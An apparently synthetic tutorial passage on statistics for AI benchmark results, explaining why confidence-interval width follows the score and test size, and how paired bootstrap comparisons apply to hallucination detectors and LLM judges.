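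Much stronger guarantees are possible, but they require wider intervals. An interval based on Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem that limits the probability that an average falls far from its expected value, has at least 95% coverage for independent items at any test size. Its half-width is 1.36/√n whatever the score, so on the 639 medical questions it would be ±5.4 points instead of ±3.9. At an accuracy of 95%, it is more than three times as wide as the normal interval.

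On tests of a few thousand independent items, the choice of method hardly changes the interval for accuracy unless the model makes very few mistakes. For a model that gets 1,500 of 2,000 items right, the normal interval runs from 73.10% to 76.90% and the Wilson interval from 73.06% to 76.85%, a difference of one item at each end. A model with a true accuracy of 99.9% makes two mistakes on average in 2,000 items. In 13.5% of tests it makes none, and its percentile interval shrinks to a point. A percentile interval for accuracy is therefore unreliable when the model makes only a handful of mistakes, however long the test.

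Intervals for F1 need a reasonable number of both true positives and errors. BERT's 77 true positives and 54 errors on the forum sentences were enough for the bootstrap and the formulas to agree. For a test with ten positives, the pseudo-count bootstrap, the Bayesian interval and the Wilson intervals for F1 that Lam and colleagues recommend are safer.

Macro-F1 can be unreliable even on tests of several thousand items, because they may include very few items of a rare class. André and colleagues extended their simulations of macro-F1 and balanced accuracy to 5,000 images because large tests are common in classification. One of their datasets has 823 images of the digestive tract in six classes, with only two images in the smallest class. At that rate, a test of 5,000 images would have about 12 from this class. That is roughly the number of positives in a 120-text test in Anglin's simulations,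 where percentile coverage was often below 95%. The rare class contributes only a sixth of macro-F1 but can contribute most of its variance, as a class with seven items did in the example from Takahashi and colleagues. A pseudo-count or a Bayesian prior can widen the interval to reflect that uncertainty, but narrowing it without losing coverage requires more images of the rare class.

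## Hard and easy tasks at the same test size: hallucination detection and other benchmarks

If the accuracy intervals from two large tests differ in width, the cause is the number of items or the score, not the method. Tests of equal size isolate the effect of the score. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) ran three such tests in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* to measure how well small programs on a laptop can detect hallucinations, which are fluent statements by a language model that its source does not support.

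Their items come from HaluEval, a benchmark with three tasks. Depending on the task, the detector sees a passage and an answer to a question, background knowledge and a reply in a conversation, or a document and its summary. In about half of the items, ChatGPT wrote the answer, reply or summary to be plausible but wrong. For each task, Faujdar and Kadvani set the detectors' thresholds on 1,000 items and tested the detectors on another 2,000.

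Three of the detectors measure how much the text overlaps with its source, in words (ROUGE-L) or in meaning (semantic similarity and BERTScore). Another uses a natural language inference (NLI) model to estimate the probability that the source implies the text. An ensemble takes a weighted average of the semantic similarity and NLI scores and had the highest AUC on all three tasks. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated text a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

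Faujdar and Kadvani published percentile bootstrap intervals, from 2,000 resamples, only for AUC. The intervals for accuracy and F1 follow from the scores. On question answering the ensemble's accuracy was 0.803, so it made 394 errors. These are the false positives and false negatives together, and with an F1 of 0.792 they imply 0.792 × 394 / (2 × 0.208) = 750 true positives. That makes 1,144 relevant items, for which the variance formula for F1 gives a half-width of 0.020. The same steps work for the other two tasks:

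| Task | Accuracy | F1 | AUC, with published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 80.3% ± 1.7 | 0.792 ± 0.020 | 0.873 (0.858 to 0.888) |
| Dialogue | 67.2% ± 2.1 | 0.694 ± 0.022 | 0.749 (0.729 to 0.770) |
| Summarisation | 55.2% ± 2.2 | 0.518 ± 0.028 | 0.574 (0.549 to 0.598) |

All three measures have their narrowest interval on the easiest task and their widest on the hardest. People who read a wide interval as a sign of a hard task assume this pattern.

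### Why the width follows the score

Accuracy enters the standard error formula only through p(1 − p), the variance of a single mark of 1 or 0. This is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. On 2,000 items the formula gives:

| Accuracy | p(1 − p) | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | ±2.2 points |
| 60% or 40% | 0.24 | ±2.1 points |
| 80% or 20% | 0.16 | ±1.8 points |
| 90% or 10% | 0.09 | ±1.3 points |
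| 99% or 1% | 0.0099 | ±0.4 points |

At a fixed test size, the width of an accuracy interval adds no information about difficulty beyond the score. The width alone is slightly less informative than the score, because accuracies of 80% and 20% give intervals of the same width.

AUC has a different formula but behaves in much the same way. On question answering, the semantic similarity detector had an AUC of 0.736, with an interval 0.042 wide. On dialogue, a harder task, the ensemble had nearly the same AUC, 0.749, and nearly the same interval width, 0.041. On question answering, the ensemble judged the same 2,000 items as the semantic similarity detector, but its interval was only 0.030 wide because its score was higher.

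For a detector that guesses, the standard error of AUC is √((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₀)), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of hallucinated and faithful texts. With about 1,000 of each, the standard error is 0.013 and the half-width is 0.025. The ensemble's half-width on summarisation is also about 0.025, because the ensemble is close to guessing on that task.

A narrow accuracy interval on an easy task can also leave the error rate uncertain relative to its size. At 99% accuracy on 2,000 items, the error rate is 1% ± 0.4 points, so the true rate could plausibly be 0.6% or 1.4%, more than twice as high. At 50% accuracy, the error rate is 50% ± 2.2 points, a margin of less than a twentieth of the estimate. A hospital that wants to know how many mistakes to expect from a highly accurate classifier therefore needs a larger test than the half-width in points suggests.

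### When marks allow partial credit

When items can earn partial credit, the score and n no longer fix the width of the interval. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied language models as judges that grade the sequences of tool calls other models plan in response to a user's request. A program graded each plan against the correct sequence on four criteria, from 0 to 1, and the judge graded the same criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge's mark for a plan is 1 minus the average gap between its grades and the program's, and its overall score is the mean of these marks in percent.

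Verma and colleagues rewrote the same requests at three levels of vagueness, keeping the correct sequence of calls the same. Each level has about 3,765 graded plans from Llama-3.3-70B, so difficulty varies while test size stays about the same. The judge QwQ-32B, which saw the correct sequence, scored 96.6% (96.3% to 96.9%) on the easy requests, 93.6% (93.2% to 94.0%) on the medium ones and 87.5% (86.9% to 88.0%) on the hard ones. Again, the interval is wider for harder requests.

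On the hard requests, however, the judge GPT-OSS-20B scored 83.9% (interval 83.5% to 84.2%) when it saw the correct sequence and 84.0% (83.3% to 84.7%) when it did not. The second interval is twice as wide, though the plans were the same and the scores nearly the same. The standard deviation of the individual marks must have been about 11 points with the correct sequence and 22 without it. If the marks had been all-or-nothing, a score of 84% on as many items would have an interval of ±1.2 points, wider than either.

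With partial credit, the interval's width reflects how unevenly the marks are distributed, which the score alone does not show. A judge can reach 84% by losing a little on most plans or a lot on a few. The width still does not measure difficulty, which was the same for both intervals.

### Below 50% the interval narrows again

HaluEval's tasks have two possible answers and nearly balanced classes, so a detector that has learned nothing scores about 50%. As such a task gets harder, accuracy falls towards 50% and the interval widens. On tasks with many possible answers, accuracy can fall below 50%, and below that point harder tasks have narrower intervals.

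Humanity's Last Exam shows the reversal on a single set of questions. It is a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning across many disciplines, and most of its 2,500 questions require a short exact answer, so guessing earns little. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model answered about 8% of the questions correctly. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. On the full exam, the half-widths are:

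- at 8%, 1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,500) = ±1.1 points;
- at 74.2%, 1.96 × √(0.742 × 0.258 / 2,500) = ±1.7 points.

The interval widened by 60% as the exam became far easier for the best models. If a later model reaches 92%, the interval's half-width will be 1.1 points, the same as in early 2025.

The reversal is also visible among models that took the same test. Shakeel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *MedSPOT*, tested 16 models on using medical-imaging software. The model sees a screenshot and an instruction, such as opening a file, and must click the right place. Each task takes two or three clicks, and scoring stops at the first wrong one. Shakeel and colleagues computed percentile intervals for the share of tasks completed, using 1,000 resamples:

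| Model | Tasks completed | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Actor | 43.5% | 36.9% to 50.0% | 13.1 points |
| UI-TARS | 30.8% | 24.3% to 37.4% | 13.1 points |
| CogAgent | 15.4% | 10.8% to 20.6% | 9.8 points |
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.9% to 5.1% | 4.2 points |
| Six models, including GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0 |

Worse models tend to have narrower intervals. GUI-Actor, the best of the 16, has the widest, so a wider interval here does not mean that the software was harder for the model.

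The scoring rule has the same effect. GPT-5 got the first click right in 16.5% of tasks, for which the normal formula gives a half-width of ±5.0 points. Shakeel and colleagues used a harder rule that counts only completed tasks, in which every click is right. Under that rule, GPT-5's score falls to 2.8% and the half-width to about ±2.1 points.

The intervals from 0% to 0% are the collapse that affects any percentile interval when all marks are equal. Shakeel and colleagues take them as confirming that these models complete no task "regardless of sampling variation". The data do not support that. The Wilson interval for zero successes runs from 0 to z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96, and with 216 tasks its upper end is about 1.75%. A model that could complete one such task in a hundred would still fail all 216 about one time in nine. (The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks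 out of 214, not 216, which makes no practical difference here.)

### Measuring against a guess

An accuracy of 55% is far above guessing on Humanity's Last Exam but only slightly above it on a task with two equally common answers. On a balanced two-way test of 2,000 items, 55% ± 2.2 points is a margin over guessing of 5 ± 2.2 points, so the uncertainty is nearly half as large as the margin. The ensemble's margin on question answering is 30.3 ± 1.7 points, so the uncertainty is about 6% of the margin. The two results look almost equally precise if you compare only their half-widths, 2.2 and 1.7 points.

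Cohen's kappa puts the margin over chance on a common scale. Anglin defines it as the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. With balanced classes, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 2 × accuracy − 1, so its half-width is twice that of accuracy. The ensemble's kappa is about 0.61 ± 0.03 on question answering, 0.34 ± 0.04 on dialogue and 0.10 ± 0.04 on summarisation.

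F1 has a less obvious baseline. A detector that labels everything as hallucinated has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), or 0.667 on a balanced test. With 2,000 items, all of them relevant, the variance formula gives a narrow interval of 0.667 ± 0.02, even though the detector is useless. The width comes entirely from chance variation in the number of positives, as it did for the rule that labelled every brain scan as Alzheimer's.

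BERTScore labelled almost every summary as hallucinated, about 1,975 of the 2,000 given its recall of 0.991 and precision of 0.492. Its F1 of 0.658 was the highest of the five detectors on that task. The published figures imply that about 980 of the summaries were hallucinated, so a detector that flagged all 2,000 would also have had an F1 of 0.658 (1,960/2,980).

BERTScore's F1 interval on summarisation has a half-width of 0.020, the same as the ensemble's on question answering. False alarms help narrow BERTScore's interval, because every faithful summary it flags becomes a relevant item. It has 1,984 relevant items, compared with 1,144 for the ensemble on question answering. On dialogue, where prevalence is nearly the same, the ensemble's F1 interval runs from 0.672 to 0.716, so its lower end is only just above the F1 of a detector that flags everything.

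Faujdar and Kadvani warn that the high F1 scores on summarisation are misleading, and their follow-up experiments show how badly F1 can rank detectors on a balanced test. They varied how much of each document the NLI detector saw. They also tried splitting the document into pieces and combining the results. The last row of the table gives the scores of a detector that flags everything:

| What the NLI detector compares with the summary | Accuracy | F1 | AUC |
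|---|---|---|---|
| First 400 characters | 52.0% | 0.649 | 0.507 |
| First 800 characters | 55.3% | 0.609 | 0.567 |
| First 1,600 characters | 59.8% | 0.611 | 0.629 |
| First 3,200 characters | 53.0% | 0.643 | 0.577 |
| The document in pieces, results averaged | 63.5% | 0.623 | 0.683 |
| Nothing (flags every summary) | 49.0% | 0.658 | 0.500 |

The always-positive detector has the highest F1 in the table, and reading only the first 400 characters gives a higher F1 than reading 1,600. The detector that reads the whole document ranks first on both accuracy and AUC. Even a narrow F1 interval cannot correct for this. The remedy is to report the always-positive detector's F1 next to the interval.

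The judge scores have a similar baseline. Each score is 1 minus the gap between the judge's grade and the program's, so a judge that gave every plan full marks would score the average of the program's grades. For Llama-3.3-70B's plans on the hard requests, that average is 84.5%, and the six judges that did not see the correct sequence scored between 83.3% and 84.6%. The full-marks baseline is much higher than the 50% that Verma and colleagues say a judge would score on average if its grades were unrelated to the program's.

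None of the six was demonstrably better on these plans than giving them all full marks. QwQ-32B with the correct sequence scored 87.5%, about three points above that baseline. On the easy requests it scored 96.6%, but the average grade there was already 96.1%, so its margin was only half a point. The published averages may weight the plans slightly differently, which could shift these comparisons by about a point.

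The level of chance can also be unclear. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests language models that have been through only the first stage of training. For each prompt, the model has to choose between an answer that meets every requirement and one that breaks some of them. Random guessing would score 50% on average, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.4% on 1,559 of the easier pairs. The confidence interval has a half-width of 2.5 points, so this score is well below chance.

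In a separate experiment, GPT-5 scored 27.1% at telling its own best answers from its worst. Li and colleagues conclude that this version of the task is too hard. But difficulty alone would lower a two-way score only to 50%, the level of random guessing. A score of 27% suggests that the model systematically preferred the answers graded as worse, or that the scoring counted something else as an error, such as a reply in the wrong format. Until the cause is known, a confidence interval around 27% has no clear interpretation.

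### What a wide interval limits

A report usually needs to establish whether the true score is above some value, such as chance level or a buyer's minimum. A wide interval makes this harder, because the answer depends on the gap between the observed score and that value, relative to the interval's half-width.

A buyer who requires at least 80% accuracy from a question-answering detector could not tell from this test whether the ensemble qualifies, because its interval runs from 78.6% to 82.0%. This is the case even though question answering is the easiest task and has the narrowest interval. If the same buyer required 60% on summaries, the ensemble would clearly fall short, because its whole interval, from 53.0% to 57.4%, is below 60%. The result for summaries is clearer despite the wider interval because the score is further from the requirement.

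The summarisation results also show that a detector can be measurably better than chance but still close to it. The ensemble's AUC interval starts at 0.549, just above the chance level of 0.5. BERTScore's AUC of 0.468 is measurably worse than chance, since its whole interval, from 0.442 to 0.493, is below 0.5. Faujdar and Kadvani point out that reversing its scores would raise the AUC to only 0.532, which is still of little use.

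The upper end of an interval is not a realistic limit on what anyone can achieve on a task, though it is sometimes taken as one. For the summaries, the top of the ensemble's interval was an AUC of 0.598, and Faujdar and Kadvani exceeded it in the same paper. Their NLI detector had received only the first 800 characters of documents with a median length of 3,458, so it missed about three-quarters of a typical document.

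They then split each document into 800-character pieces and compared every sentence of the summary with every piece. For each sentence they kept the score of the piece that supported it best, then averaged these scores over the sentences. With the same model on the same laptop, the AUC rose to 0.683, but this took about twenty times as many model runs. They give no interval for this AUC because they did not keep the individual scores, but an interval for accuracy can be calculated without them. Accuracy was 63.5% ± 2.1, compared with 55.3% ± 2.2 for the single pass, and the two ranges do not overlap.

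This does not contradict the first interval, which estimated the true score of one fixed detector and does not limit the score of a better one. Humanity's Last Exam is a more extreme example: in early 2025 the upper end of the best model's interval was about 9.1%, and less than two years later a model scored 74.2%.

Changing the scoring rule can move a model's score outside its own confidence interval. GUI-Actor proposes several places to click, and Shakeel and colleagues counted a click as right if any of its five best guesses hit the target. It completed 33.6% of the tasks with three guesses and 28.0% with one, both below the published interval of 36.9% to 50.0%.

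The width also does not show how much of the difficulty is irreducible. One detector might have an accuracy of 55% because each summary is nearly a coin toss for it. Another might always be right on 55% of the summaries and always wrong on the rest, because the altered fact lies in a part of the document that it does not read. Both have a variance of 0.55 × 0.45 per item and the same interval. Letting the second detector read further could fix its errors, but no change that simple would help the first.

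Distinguishing these cases requires examining the errors or running another experiment. Faujdar and Kadvani did both. They found that the hallucinations their detector missed differed from faithful summaries by a single altered fact, and that the shortened document ended before the part covering that fact. When they showed the detector 3,200 characters, its AUC fell back to 0.577, because such inputs are longer than the model's configured maximum. Part of the difficulty therefore came from a setting they could change, and part came from a limit of that particular model.

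On the hard requests, without the correct sequence, the judges' scores mostly fell between 77% and 82% regardless of the judge's size, which Verma and colleagues call a structural ceiling. Their argument rests on the agreement between judges, which is better evidence of a limit than the width of any interval. But at least part of the ceiling came from the prompt, which told the judges to start from full marks. When Verma and colleagues changed the starting point to half marks, scores rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points on plans from the two weakest models and by at most 1.0 on the others.

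### How many items a hard task needs

The number of items needed for a half-width h, 1.96² × p(1 − p)/h², is highest at 50%:

| Expected accuracy | Items for ±5 points | Items for ±2 points | Items for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |
| 70% or 30% | 323 | 2,017 | 8,068 |
| 80% or 20% | 246 | 1,537 | 6,147 |
| 90% or 10% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |

A designer who does not know how well models will do can safely plan for 50% accuracy. If models then score 90%, the test is 2.8 times as large as it needed to be for the chosen precision. The size needed for a given precision also changed for Humanity's Last Exam as model scores changed. Its 2,500 questions gave a margin of ±1.1 points at first, and the margin will be no wider than ±2.0 whatever a model scores.

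This formula gives too few items when scores are high and tests are small. Anglin calculated the number of items needed for an interval that adds two successes and two failures to the data, a close relative of the Wilson interval. For ±2.5 points at the 95% confidence level, that interval needs 1,288 items at 70% accuracy and 314 at 95% accuracy, and the simple formula gives almost the same numbers. For ±10 points at 95% accuracy, Anglin's interval needs 31 items, while the simple formula gives 19.

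Showing that a model beats chance requires a different calculation. Suppose that a detector's true accuracy on a balanced two-way task is 55%. With 385 items the half-width is 5 points, but the observed score will fall below 55% about half the time, and the interval will then include 50%. For an 80% chance that the interval excludes 50%, the test needs

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780 items.

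If the true accuracy were 52%, it would need about 4,900, since the number grows with the inverse square of the margin.

Measuring a small margin with the same relative precision as a large one takes many more test examples. The ensemble beat guessing by 30.3 points on question answering, with a confidence interval half-width of about 6% of that margin. On summarisation the margin was 5.2 points, so the same relative precision would require a half-width of 0.3 points. That would take more than 100,000 summaries, and HaluEval has 10,000.

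Faujdar and Kadvani limited each task to 3,000 items to keep the running time on a laptop practical. At 3.9 items per second, the NLI detector could score the 9,000 summaries left after setting the threshold in about 40 minutes, which would reduce the half-width for accuracy to ±1.0 points. The reported ±2.2 therefore reflects the limit on running time as much as the task.

### Hard subsets that are also small

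A benchmark's difficult items are often fewer than its easy ones, because experts have to write or check them. The interval for the hard part is then wide for two reasons at once. The ratio of the two half-widths separates them:

ratio = √( p₁(1 − p₁) / (p₂(1 − p₂)) ) × √( n₂ / n₁ ),

where p₁ and n₁ belong to the hard subset and p₂ and n₂ to the easy one. The first factor is the effect of the scores and the second the effect of the sizes.

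A model might have an accuracy of 0.90 ± 0.01 on one benchmark and 0.60 ± 0.08 on another, using 95% intervals. The second interval is 8 times as wide. The difference in accuracy accounts for a factor of √(0.24/0.09) ≈ 1.6, and the difference in test size accounts for the remaining factor of 4.9. The first benchmark must have about 3,460 items and the second about 144. If both had 3,460 items, the second interval would be 0.60 ± 0.016. For accuracies between 50% and 90%, the difference in accuracy can change the width by a factor of at most 1.7, so if two such intervals differ by more than that, the tests differ in size.

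In MedSPOT, one of the hardest programs also has the fewest tasks. Shakeel and colleagues rank the programs in this benchmark by how many tasks the models complete on average. Orthanc, a server for medical images, is among the hardest and has 10 tasks. ITK-SNAP, a program for outlining structures in scans, is the easiest and has 20. GUI-Actor completed 50% of the tasks in Orthanc (Wilson interval 24% to 76%) and 70% in ITK-SNAP (48% to 85%). Orthanc's interval is about 15 points wider than ITK-SNAP's, but it would be only about 3 points wider if Orthanc also had 20 tasks and the score stayed at 50%. Shakeel and colleagues treat results for single programs as indicative only, and plan to expand the benchmark to more than 500 tasks.

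Hard subsets are sometimes larger than easy ones. Li and colleagues set the difficulty of each pair of answers by how many requirements the worse one breaks. In the part of their test on complex instructions, 1,930 pairs have one broken requirement, the hardest level, and 1,559 have five, the easiest. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.1% ± 2.0 on the hard pairs and 93.1% ± 1.3 on the easy ones. The difference in scores alone would make the hard interval 1.8 times as wide as the easy one, but the larger number of hard pairs reduces the ratio to 1.6.

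Verma and colleagues avoid the problem by writing every request at all three levels, so that each level has the same number of items and the same correct answers. Where that is impossible, a benchmark paper can report the number of items next to every subset score, so that readers can work out how much of an interval's width comes from the subset's size.

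## Comparing two models on the same items: methods for improving an AI judge

When people use a benchmark to choose between models, as they often do, they need to know the difference between two scores on the same items. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured many such differences while looking for cheap ways to improve AI judges, which are language models that rate other models' answers. Their items come from RewardBench 2, and each has a query and four responses, one of them correct. The judge rates every response from 1 to 10 and gets the item right only if it rates the correct response above the other three.

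Their ensembling method averages eight ratings of each response. A criterion is one extra sentence in the prompt, such as an instruction to check the reasoning in a mathematical answer. Calibration shows the judge an example it has already rated.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, the criterion raised accuracy from 71.7% ± 2.1 to 74.7% ± 2.1 with one rating per response, and from 81.5% ± 1.8 to 83.6% ± 1.7 with eight. The intervals overlap in both cases, but Lail and Markham report that the judge with the criterion scored higher in more than 99.9% of paired bootstrap resamples in each.

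### Why overlapping intervals do not show that models are equal

When two models take separate tests, the squares of their standard errors add. Two half-widths of 2.1 points therefore give the difference a half-width of √(2.1² + 2.1²) = 3.0 points, less than their sum of 4.2. If both scores have the same standard error, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the scores are 2.77 standard errors apart, but the two models' own 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart.

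In the judge study, the criterion raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the 183 mathematics items from 61.2% ± 6.8 to 73.2% ± 6.4. The intervals overlap between 66.8% and 68.0%, but the difference is 12.0 ± 9.3 points even if one treats the two scores as coming from separate tests.

When both models answer the same items, the separate intervals leave out something else: how often the models succeed and fail together. Suppose model A scores 76% and model B 74% on the same 2,000 items. Two very different sets of results fit those scores:

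| | Models that fail together | Models that fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,420 | 1,120 |
| Only A right | 100 | 400 |
| Only B right | 60 | 360 |
| Both wrong | 420 | 120 |
| A's accuracy | 76% ± 1.9 | 76% ± 1.9 |
| B's accuracy | 74% ± 1.9 | 74% ± 1.9 |
| Difference | 2.0 ± 1.2 points | 2.0 ± 2.7 points |

The separate intervals overlap and are identical in both columns. Only the first column shows that A is better.

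Checking whether a rival's published score falls inside one's own interval is no better, because it leaves out both the rival's uncertainty and the overlap in failures. B's 74% is just below A's interval, which starts at 74.1%, so A would win by this check in both columns.

Comparing two judges on different sets of items can also hide a difference between them. Lail and Markham tuned a blend of a small and a large judge on 80% of their items and tested it on the remaining 343 or so, where it scored 80.2% ± 4.2. They conclude that the blend does not beat the large judge, but the large judge's 81.5% comes from all the items. It might have scored 78% or 85% on those 343. Lail and Markham had stored its ratings, so they could have compared the two judges on those items without another model call.

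### The paired bootstrap

Bestgen (2022), in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval*, sets out a procedure that works for any metric:

1. Put both models' results for each item side by side. For accuracy these are two marks of 1 or 0. For F1 they are the human label and the two predicted labels.
2. Compute the difference between the two scores on the whole test.
3. Draw n items with replacement, taking both models' results for every item drawn.
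4. Score each model on this resample and subtract.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 B times and take the 95% percentile interval of the differences.

Drawing separate items for each model in step 3 would give the interval for two separate tests.

Items that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference in accuracy. If, out of n items, only A is right on b and only B is right on c, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. With b = 100 and c = 60, it is 0.63 percentage points, and A beats B in about 99.9% of paired resamples. With b = 400 and c = 360, it is 1.38 points, and A beats B in about 93%. Lail and Markham report this percentage instead of an interval for the difference, but it does not show how large the gain might be.

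F1 has no equally short formula, but the same steps apply. BERT's F1 on the forum sentences was 0.740, against 0.731 for an earlier team's version. Suppose that version found 75 suggestions and raised 43 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.732, and that its labels differed from BERT's on 17 sentences, 6 of them suggestions. The difference would be 0.009 ± 0.037, compared with ±0.095 for two separate tests. The paired interval is narrower partly because a resample with fewer suggestions tends to lower both F1 scores.

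The number of disagreements limits this method more than n does. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning, therefore uses an exact test when fewer than ten predictions differ. O'Connor's *Statistical Testing in NLP (II)* (2018) teaches an exact test that assumes the models are equally good and treats each disagreement as a fair coin toss. If eight disagreements favour model A and one favours model B, the probability of a split at least that lopsided in either direction is 3.9%.

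In simulations of paired right-or-wrong marks, Arawjo found that no bootstrap variant reached its intended coverage, even with 100 items. Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval instead, which adds one to each of the two disagreement counts.

### Which gains survive

A paired comparison needs items that both judges completed. In Lail and Markham's study, content filters blocked some prompts, and not always the same ones, so the number of scored items varied. They recomputed the main GPT accuracies on the 1,710 items scored in all four main runs, and none changed by more than 0.2 points.

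The next table lists the main gains and the half-width for two separate tests, calculated from the published intervals. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 are Claude models from Anthropic.

| Judge | Change | Accuracy | Gain, as if from separate tests | Share of paired resamples won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Eight ratings instead of one | 71.7% to 81.5% | 9.8 ± 2.8 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | Criterion, one rating | 71.7% to 74.7% | 3.0 ± 3.0 | over 99.9% |
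| GPT-5.4 | Criterion, eight ratings | 81.5% to 83.6% | 2.1 ± 2.5 | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Calibration, eight ratings | 81.5% to 81.7% | 0.2 ± 2.5 | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Criterion, one rating | 72.3% to 74.1% | 1.8 ± 3.0 | not reported |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Criterion, eight ratings | 82.7% to 83.4% | 0.7 ± 2.5 | not reported |
| Haiku 4.5 | Criterion, eight ratings | 84.8% to 85.8% | 1.0 ± 2.4 | not reported |

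The gain from eight ratings is clear without pairing, but establishing the criterion's gain on GPT-5.4 requires the paired comparison. That gain was 2.1 points and was positive in 99.9% of resamples, which implies a standard error of at most about 0.7 points. The criterion can therefore have changed the outcome on at most about 8% of items. Adding calibration to eight ratings produced no detectable further gain.

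The Claude results are weaker. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. The half-width of one model's confidence interval is therefore a rough margin for the difference. That margin is 1.7 to 2.2 points for the Claude judges, and none of their gains from the criterion exceeds it. Lail and Markham write that their gains carry over between providers. That is true of ensembling, which added 10.4 points on Sonnet, but the results don't show it for the criterion.

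Single categories are harder still to judge. These are GPT-5.4's results with one rating:

| Category | Items | Without criterion | With criterion | Gain, as if from separate tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 183 | 61.2% ± 6.8 | 73.2% ± 6.4 | 12.0 ± 9.3 |
| Safety | 441 | 87.3% ± 3.2 | 90.6% ± 2.8 | 3.3 ± 4.3 |
| Focus | 495 | 70.1% ± 4.1 | 72.3% ± 4.0 | 2.2 ± 5.7 |
| Factuality | 475 | 76.4% ± 3.8 | 77.9% ± 3.7 | 1.5 ± 5.3 |
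| Precise instruction following | 159 | 34.0% ± 7.6 | 32.1% ± 7.3 | −1.9 ± 10.5 |

Lail and Markham call the gains on focus and factuality not significant because they are smaller than the ±4-point margin around each score. They may be right, but a paired interval would have tested this. The gain on focus is 11 of the 495 items, and it would be distinguishable from zero if the criterion changed the outcome on no more than about 31 items.

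Only the gain on mathematics has an unpaired confidence interval that excludes zero, and that gain did not carry over to Sonnet. With eight ratings, the criterion lowered Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics by 13.7 ± 7.7 points, from 89.0% to 75.3%.

### Hard tasks and shared failures

Pairing helps more when the models' marks are more strongly correlated across items. If two scores have the same standard error and their marks have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is √(2(1 − r)) times that of one score. This factor is 1.41 at r = 0, 1 at r = 0.5 and 0.63 at r = 0.8. Bowyer and colleagues note that negative correlation can make the paired interval wider than the unpaired one.

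Two models' results on the same items are usually positively correlated. In *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, Yeh (2000) compared two different programs that find grammatical relations in text. The correlation was between 0.29 and 0.53 on nine of ten subsets of the test, and about zero on the tenth. In 37 of 40 comparisons between variants of one program, the correlation was 0.5 or more.

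GPT-5.2 answered 27 more of the 639 medical questions correctly than o4-mini. The paired interval for this difference excludes zero only if one model was right and the other wrong on about 190 questions or fewer, which requires a correlation of at least 0.4 between their results. That threshold is near the middle of Yeh's range for unrelated programs, so the published scores are not enough to tell whether the interval excludes zero.

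Difficulty can raise or lower the correlation between two models' errors, depending on why a task is hard. Sometimes every model fails on the same items. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on Fermi estimation, which asks for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with measures less sensitive to extreme items. These correlations are for the size of errors rather than right-or-wrong marks, but they suggest that a benchmark can rank such models more precisely than their separate intervals imply.

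On other hard tasks the models guess. Two detectors that each label 55% of 2,000 summaries correctly, with unrelated mistakes, would disagree on about 990, and the confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy would be ±3.1 points. If they mostly failed on the same summaries and disagreed on only 200, that interval would be ±1.4 points. Each detector's own interval would be ±2.2 points in both cases. A wide interval around one model's score on a hard task is therefore not enough to tell how well the task can separate two models.

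Randomness in a model's answers also weakens the correlation. Miller shows that pairing cancels only the differences in difficulty between items. Averaging each model's marks over several answers to every question reduces the remaining variation. Wang gives an example for models that solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test. Two unpaired scores must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05, compared with 8 points when paired and 2 to 4 when paired and averaged over many answers.

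### Tests of significance or intervals for the difference

Language researchers adopted resampling for comparisons because their metrics are hard to analyse. Koehn (2004) proposed the bootstrap for machine translation, where the standard score, BLEU, has no simple formula for its error. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, examined the paired bootstrap on systems from public competitions. Smaller gains were significant between systems from the same research group, whose outputs tend to be alike, than between systems from different groups.

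They also checked the test against a known answer. They treated a collection of 24,000 sentences as the whole population, drew test sets of 1,600 sentences from it, and compared pairs of parsers on them. In 92% of the 942 comparisons with a p-value between 0.04 and 0.06, the parser that scored higher on the test set was also better on the full collection.

Bestgen prefers giving a confidence interval for the difference between two models to stating only whether it is significant, because a large enough test makes any difference significant, however trivial. In one of Bestgen's examples, two programs that classify opinions in laptop reviews differed by almost 5 points of accuracy, with an interval from 1.3 to about 8. A significance test shows only that the difference is real, while the interval also shows that it could be too small to matter, which is useful to know if the better program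 costs more to run. Bestgen also points out that outsiders can seldom compute such an interval, since they need the rival's prediction for every item, and recommends that authors publish their predictions.

### Comparing many models at once

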